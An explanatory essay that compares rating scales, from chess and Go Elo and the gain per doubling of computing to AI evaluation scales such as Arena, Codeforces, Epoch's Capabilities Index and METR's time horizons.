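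Whether chess or Go programs improved faster depends on how many Elo points a stone is worth. Under the current European formula, gaining one stone a year at 15 kyu is slightly slower than gaining 50 Elo points a year in chess, while at 6 dan it is almost four times as fast. A Go program that improves steadily in stones is therefore speeding up in Elo. Grace makes the general point that progress that slows on one measure accelerates on another.

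Thompson and colleagues average over longer periods and measure all progress in Elo points. They find that programs have gained 37.6 points a year in chess since 1957 and 84 points a year in Go since the 1970s. They converted Go ranks to Elo, so the Go figure also depends on the conversion.

The 2013 study and the 2020 accounts are both out of date, and AI Impacts warns that nobody has updated the 2013 findings. At that time, the top chess ratings seemed to have stalled since a jump in 2008, when Rybka 3 appeared, but the stall didn't last. On the CCRL list, Stockfish 13, from 2021, is 379 points stronger than Stockfish 3, from 2013, a gain of about 47 points a year. In Go, AlphaGo gained about 2,000 points on DeepMind's scale in about two years. Even at the highest value of a stone in the previous section, that is well over one stone a year, though much of the measured gain comes from games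 between versions of AlphaGo.

### Rating gained from each doubling of computing

Computing gives a unit that needs neither a beginner nor a champion. In many experiments, a program's rating follows the rule

Elo = a + b × log₁₀(computing)

where b is the gain from ten times as much computing. The gain from a doubling is 0.301 × b. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that this is a power law in disguise, in which Bradley–Terry strength grows as computing raised to the power b/400.

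Thompson and colleagues fitted such a line to 31 chess programs and 104 Go programs. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or 73 and 74 points per doubling. At that rate, a program with twice the computing power of its opponent should score about 60% against it.

The closeness of the two numbers means less than it seems to. The Go number relies on ranks inferred from programs' handicap games and converted to ratings with the European federation's conversion. If the result is on the GoR scale, 246 points are about two and a half ranks, which under the current European formula are worth 116 Elo points at 15 kyu, 279 at 1 dan and 526 at 6 dan. Individual programs also typically lie about 400 points from the line in Go, compared with 180 in chess.

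Experiments can measure the effect of computing power directly by running the same program with different amounts of it. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other and found that each extra ply of lookahead (one move by one side) added about 200 points. Grace cites an estimate that an extra ply needs six times the speed, which works out to 77 points per doubling of speed. The gain shrank once Belle's rating passed 2000. In a 2008 test of two Go programs, a doubling of computing was worth about 100 points, also with diminishing gains.

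The gain per doubling depends on the software as well as on the game. In a 2025 post in *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek tested five versions of Stockfish, each searching a fixed number of positions per move. The largest gain from doubling that number was 100 points for version 1.31, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16. The 319-point gain occurs only when the engine searches very few positions. As the number grows, each doubling adds less, and ratings approach a ceiling that Kominek puts near 4000 with his starting positions. He attributes the ceiling to draws, which become the usual result once engines make only about one mistake in 1,000 moves.

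In Hex, two players place pieces on a board of hexagons, and the first to connect their two sides wins. There are no draws. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and rate every network relative to it.

Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. A network with twice the compute should therefore win about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. He notes that its chance of winning would be exactly two thirds if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won.

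In Hex, the distance from random play to perfect play grew by 500 Elo points with each step in board size, but the gain from doubling the computing stayed the same, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also notes. We therefore can't judge how deep a game is from the computing needed to gain a point. Neumann and Gros found similar exponents in the much smaller games Connect Four and Pentago.

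These Hex figures are for training, while the chess figures are mostly for search during play. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search.

### Where draws and pools come back in

We can also measure a program's lead over humans by how much we must slow it down to bring it level with the champion. *Measuring hardware overhang* did this for Stockfish 8. The engine fell to Kasparov's level, about 2850, at 68 million instructions per second, the speed of a home computer of 1994. It started at about 100,000 million, so its lead was a factor of roughly 1,500 in computing speed, or between ten and eleven doublings. This calculation doesn't require a rating for beginners. But the engine's 2850 rating comes from an engine scale rather than from games with Kasparov, so any error in that scale changes the number of doublings.

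Draws cause more trouble among the strongest engines. In *Elo gain by core doubling*, fastgm had copies of the engine Komodo 14 play 3,000 games at each doubling of processor threads. The last column shows the lead counting only wins and losses.

| Threads | Elo lead | Draws | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 78 | 67.7% | 290 |
| 8 against 4 | 59 | 72.9% | 252 |
| 32 against 16 | 25 | 81.0% | 138 |
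| 64 against 32 | 33 | 80.9% | 189 |
| 128 against 64 | 4 | 84.4% | 26 |

From the first row to the fourth, the Elo lead falls by 58% and the decisive lead by 35%, so draws account for only part of the shrinking gain. The final row is also misleading because the computer had only 64 processor cores, so going from 64 threads to 128 didn't double the computing power. Threads also duplicate some of each other's work. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports an efficiency of about 50% for 64 threads in one fast test.

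Some forum users conclude that speed hardly matters any more. In *Doubling of time control*, the user Laskos estimated that Komodo would gain nothing from doubling its thinking time once it reached 3700 to 3800 on the CCRL scale. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, put the gain at about 70 points in the past and almost zero today. Another user replied that if this were true, we could halve the thinking time repeatedly without loss. Repeated halving must eventually weaken an engine, so the gain must be small only near present speeds and time controls.

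Blass also asked whether top Go programs gain more. Nobody in the thread had measured this. KataGo's developers estimate 150 to 250 points, well above Blass's 70 for chess, but part of the difference may come from the absence of draws in Go and from KataGo's games against itself.

### How much of the progress came from hardware

Grace concluded in 2013 that hardware could account for about half the progress in both games, but called the chess evidence very noisy. A later experiment gives a smaller share for chess.

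*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* first matched a modern Stockfish against Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which made the gap impossible to measure. It then matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times as fast between those years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation raised its rating by about 189 Elo points, but it needed 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13.

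The gap between the two versions is 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions. The versions played with similar computing in both cases, so the gap measures software alone. Total progress also includes the 189-point hardware gain, which makes the hardware share 33% (189 out of 568) on the CCRL figures and 23% (189 out of 820) on Stockfish's own. The post gets 30% to 50% because it divides the 189 points by the software gap instead of by total progress.

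We can also estimate hardware's share without using ratings. Hardware became eight times faster, which is three doublings, and the factor of 32 means that better software was worth another five. Hardware therefore supplied three of the eight doublings, or 38%. This calculation avoids the disagreement between the two rating lists, but all the games were fast, with at most 30 seconds each.

Thompson and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they report that computing explains 88% of the variation in chess programs' ratings and 49% in Go. But they fit a line with computing as its only input, so these percentages include the effect of anything else that improved along with computing, and software improved over the same decades. They defend a causal reading by citing engineers' tests, which show that faster machines play better, but those tests don't establish that computing's share is 88%.

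Other tests favour software even more strongly. In an exchange with syzygy (2025) in *The future of computer chess*, a user posted a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine of 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish on the same hardware. Fruit lost heavily despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, or about 20 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years.

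Kominek's curves also show a larger gain from software than from faster hardware, but he explained in a later post in the same thread why he thinks the credit can't be fully divided. Stockfish's developers test their changes on what is in effect a supercomputer, then release a program that runs on a phone. The improvement counts as software when we test it on the phone, although the developers needed the hardware to find it.

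## Ratings for AI systems outside board games

Chess and Go ratings are based on the results of games between opponents. A language model that writes text or computer code has no opponent and no win or loss, so rating it requires a substitute. Four scales in current use handle this differently. The Arena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, matches models against one another and has people vote on the winner. Codeforces ratings compare models with human contestants on a programming website. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, rates models by their results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks and measures how long skilled people need for the same work.

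| Scale | What sets the zero | What one unit means | Who is in the pool | Are humans on the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | A convention | A fixed change in the odds of winning a vote | AI models | No, they only vote |
| Codeforces | The website's own ratings | A fixed change in the odds of finishing higher | Human contestants, with models added afterwards | Yes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Two reference models | A twentieth of the gap between those models | Models and benchmarks | No |
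| METR's time horizon | Zero time | An hour of a skilled person's work | Models and timed tasks | Their working times form the scale |

### Arena: votes between models

Arena users see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote on which is better. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, treating each vote as a game. The fit determines only the gaps between the AI models' scores, so the overall level of the scores is a convention. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's presentation of the leaderboard's ranking software, includes a short example in which the best model in a set of votes from July 2025 scores 1124.

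The table turns some scores for 23 to 29 November 2026, published in IT Home's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), into expected shares of the vote.

| Board and leader | Compared with | Gap | Leader's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | 2nd: Gemini 4 Argon, 1520 | 7 | 51% |
| Text: Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | 10th: Claude Opus 4.7, 1501 | 26 | 54% |
| Text: Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | 30th: Claude Opus 4.8, 1482 | 45 | 56% |
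| Web development: Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 | 2nd: Claude Opus 5.5, 1820 | 2 | 50% |
| Web development: Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 | 10th: GPT 6.1 Sol, 1745 | 77 | 61% |
| Web development: Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 | 30th: MiMo V2.6 Flash, 1637 | 185 | 74% |

The ratings of the top 30 models on the text board span less than one skill step, where a step is the gap at which the stronger model is expected to win 60% of the time. IT Home warns readers not to compare scores across boards. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 1527 on the text board and 1769 on the web development board at the same setting.

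The wider gaps in web development may partly reflect how much voters agree. Most people will prefer a working web page to a broken one, but they can disagree about two competent answers to a general question. Careless voting also narrows the gaps. If attentive voters prefer one model 75% of the time, it leads by 191 points. If a third of all votes are random, its share falls to 67% and its lead to 120 points. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Such filtering can widen a gap even when the models haven't changed.

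The changelog also describes two corrections from May 2026. In some battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias, much as a chess model can allow for White's advantage in moving first.

Voters may also find two answers equally good. The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so an analyst has to drop tied votes or count them as half a win for each side. Counting them as half wins shrinks a lead, as draws do in chess. For battles that begin in an ordinary chat with one model, Arena uses only votes that choose a winner.

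Models can also be tied in the ranking because their scores are uncertain. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank that the error margins allow. In the November figures, Gemini 4 Carbon has an error margin of 10 points and its interval overlaps those of the next three models, so it could rank anywhere from first to fourth.

### The dispute over private testing

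A model's score can also depend on how many versions its developer tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, according to BetaKit's report on the paper. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the live leaderboard also raised the best score, in some cases even when the versions were identical.

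Luck alone would produce a much smaller gain. If ten identical models each receive a score with a 95% margin of 10 points, the best score will be about 8 points above their shared true rating on average. An average gain of 100 points requires variants whose true ratings differ with a standard deviation of about 65 points. New votes after release can remove the 8 points due to luck, but not the gain from choosing a version that suits Arena's voters.

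Chatbot Arena's operator, LMArena, disputed several of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the numbers in the plot behind the 100-point claim were unrelated to Chatbot Arena, and said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8% as the paper reported. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison thought this didn't address the most interesting point, which was that a company could still submit dozens of models and pick the winner.

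The Logic, a Canadian news site, also quoted LMArena as saying that private testing helps developers find the version the community likes best and does not make the leaderboard biased. This defence is reasonable if a score is meant to show what Arena's voters like, but much less convincing if a reader takes the score as a measure of general ability, because a developer can choose a version for its style.

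The critics wanted a cap on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing those with low scores. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets every developer test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and withdraw unreleased ones. But a model that Arena tested before release keeps a "preliminary" label until it has collected enough new votes, and developers cannot stop the test of an already public model. These rules deal with lucky scores better than they deal with developers selecting the variant that best suits voters' taste.

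### Codeforces: ratings among human programmers

Codeforces holds timed programming contests and rates contestants on a scale similar to Elo's, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of finishing higher. Unlike Arena, it has ratings for a large pool of people. In November 2024, a contestant at the 51st percentile had 1088 points and one at the 90th had 1603, according to *CodeElo* (2025). The stronger of these two should finish higher in about 95% of contests.

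Developers usually estimate a model's rating from past contests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calculated where a model would have finished in each contest and chose the rating that made those results most likely. OpenAI checked that the method recovered the known ratings of human contestants.

*Solvita* (2026) uses a related method to rate a system that solves programming problems. It inserts the system into the standings of a contest and finds the rating at which the expected number of people ahead of the system equals the actual number. Suppose the human contestants are rated 1500, 1900 and 2300, and the system finishes behind one of them. At a rating of about 2114, their respective chances of finishing ahead of it are 3%, 23% and 75%, so the expected number of people ahead is about one. The paper calls the result an estimate for that contest and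 does not claim an official Codeforces rating.

Another method treats each problem as an opponent. Codeforces gives a problem a difficulty of 2000 if a contestant rated 2000 has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) uses these difficulties to rate models. If a model solves a problem rated 2000 and fails one rated 2400, its best-fitting rating is 2200. At that rating, it has a 76% chance of solving the first problem and a 24% chance of solving the second, so the expected number of solutions is one, which matches the result. A model that solves every problem has no finite best-fitting rating, so the method adds a prior assumption about which ratings are plausible.

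The two approaches can give different ratings. Contest standings can reflect penalties as well as solved problems, while the problem method records only whether a solution was accepted. A model may also get more attempts or computation in one test than in another, so *Solvita* fixes a contest-time configuration for its runs.

OpenAI estimated in early 2025 that its model o3 would rank among the top 200 active contestants, though the best people remained much stronger. That estimate is too old to describe current models, but the methods are still in use. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) rates models from problem difficulties. Human contestants become less useful for measuring models as the models improve, because finishing first in every contest would set only a lower limit on a program's lead, as AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins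 did in Go.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index: benchmarks as opponents

No single benchmark covers several years of progress. An easy one stops separating models once they all score near 100%, and older models score near zero on a hard one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines benchmarks by putting them and the models on one scale. Epoch AI uses this approach in its index.

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. In its simplest form, the expected score on a benchmark is

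Score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. The calculation estimates all these values together from many models' results, and Epoch AI uses Bayesian methods to represent the uncertainty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, just as a chain of games links two chess players.

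The formula resembles Elo's, but a given Elo lead always predicts the same expected score, while in the index the expected score also depends on each benchmark's α. For example, if two benchmarks have a difficulty of 140 and α values of 0.1 and 0.3, a model at 150 should score 73% on the first and 95% on the second. The model's ten-point lead over another model at 140 does not predict a particular share of wins.

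Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero point but a fixed unit, whereas Epoch AI had to choose both for its scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. If it had chosen 100 and 200 instead, every ten-point lead would have become a 50-point lead with no change in any result. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and its absolute values meaningless. Relative gaps are still useful, because a gain of ten points on the current scale is twice a gain of five under either choice.

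The index is meant to be linear, so a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This linearity comes from the fitted model and does not show that the two steps took equal effort or have equal practical effects. A single scale also leaves out differences in kind. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so adding humans to the scale would require more than testing a few volunteers.

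### METR's time horizon: an hour of human work

METR measures AI models in human working time, a unit that comes from outside the tests. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete with a stated probability, where length is how long a skilled person takes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed on the tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts.

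It then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. With t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon, the curve can take the form

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should complete 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is half an hour. A task in this model is like an opponent whose Elo rating rises with the logarithm of its length.

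A two-hour horizon refers to a person's working time, and the model may need much less. The model's chance of success also differs between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Using time as the unit gives METR two advantages over Elo. Time has a real zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice a two-hour one. Adding a new model also doesn't change the units, and another group can time its own people on new tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite and found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days. Both trend lines used the same three estimates for the oldest models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

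An eight-hour horizon in software does not imply an eight-hour horizon in other work, though. In another post of January 2026, METR reported similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The human times also depend on who does the tasks. METR's testers see each task for the first time, so an employee who already knows the project might finish much faster. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is very small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary jobs in several ways, including automatic scoring and the lack of interaction with other people. These objections affect the length of a horizon more directly than its growth, because the doubling time would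 stay the same if every human time were too long by the same factor.

### When the longest tasks run out

On 8 May 2026, METR added a warning to its results: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." A logistic fit needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, so once a model solves many of the hardest tasks, few data constrain the upper end of its estimated range.

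The uncertainty was already large below that limit. In April, the newsletter Understanding AI cited METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper figure is 13 times the lower, or nearly four doublings. Estimates in this range also depend more on the details of the analysis. METR said in March 2026 that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

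METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding longer tasks can extend the scale, but tasks that require judgment may need human scoring, which brings back some of the problems of Arena's votes.

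Results from ordinary research work give shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If we place each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. This is a rough estimate from two groups, and success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

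Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that METR's graph greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. The OpenAI figures support him on the length of the tasks, but they don't show that METR made an equally large error on its own tasks, because the two organizations used different tasks and judged success differently.

### A lead of 100 points on Arena and in chess

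A 100-point lead of one language model over another on Arena resembles the gap between chess players rated 2000 and 1900 only in that both predict an expected score of 0.64 for the higher-rated side. This assumes that both scales use Elo's formula with a divisor of 400 and fit their data well.

An Arena result depends on what a voter wanted and noticed, whereas a chess result follows from the rules. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to get 64% of the votes between them. The same lead could come from giving a clearly better answer to 28% of requests and an equally good one to the rest, where voters choose at random, or from giving a slightly better answer to every request.

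The same lead also has a very different relative size in each pool. In chess, it is half an American rating class and less than 4% of the 2,782 points between the lowest US Chess rating and Carlsen's peak. On Arena's text board, it is more than twice the gap between first and thirtieth place. We can't express the Arena lead as a share of the human range because no person has an Arena score.

Comparisons of progress have the same problem. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* gives the top score on Arena's web development board as 1691 on 21 August 2026. By late November the top score was 1822, a rise of 131 points in about three months. Stockfish 18 gained at most 46 points over version 17. The larger gain on the web development board doesn't show that language models improved faster than chess engines, because most games between top engines end in draws, which shrink Stockfish's gain,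 and a voter can prefer one web page to another even when both work. If the scale has not drifted, the new leader should win about 68% of votes against a model at the August leader's score. Stockfish 18 should score at most about 57% against version 17.
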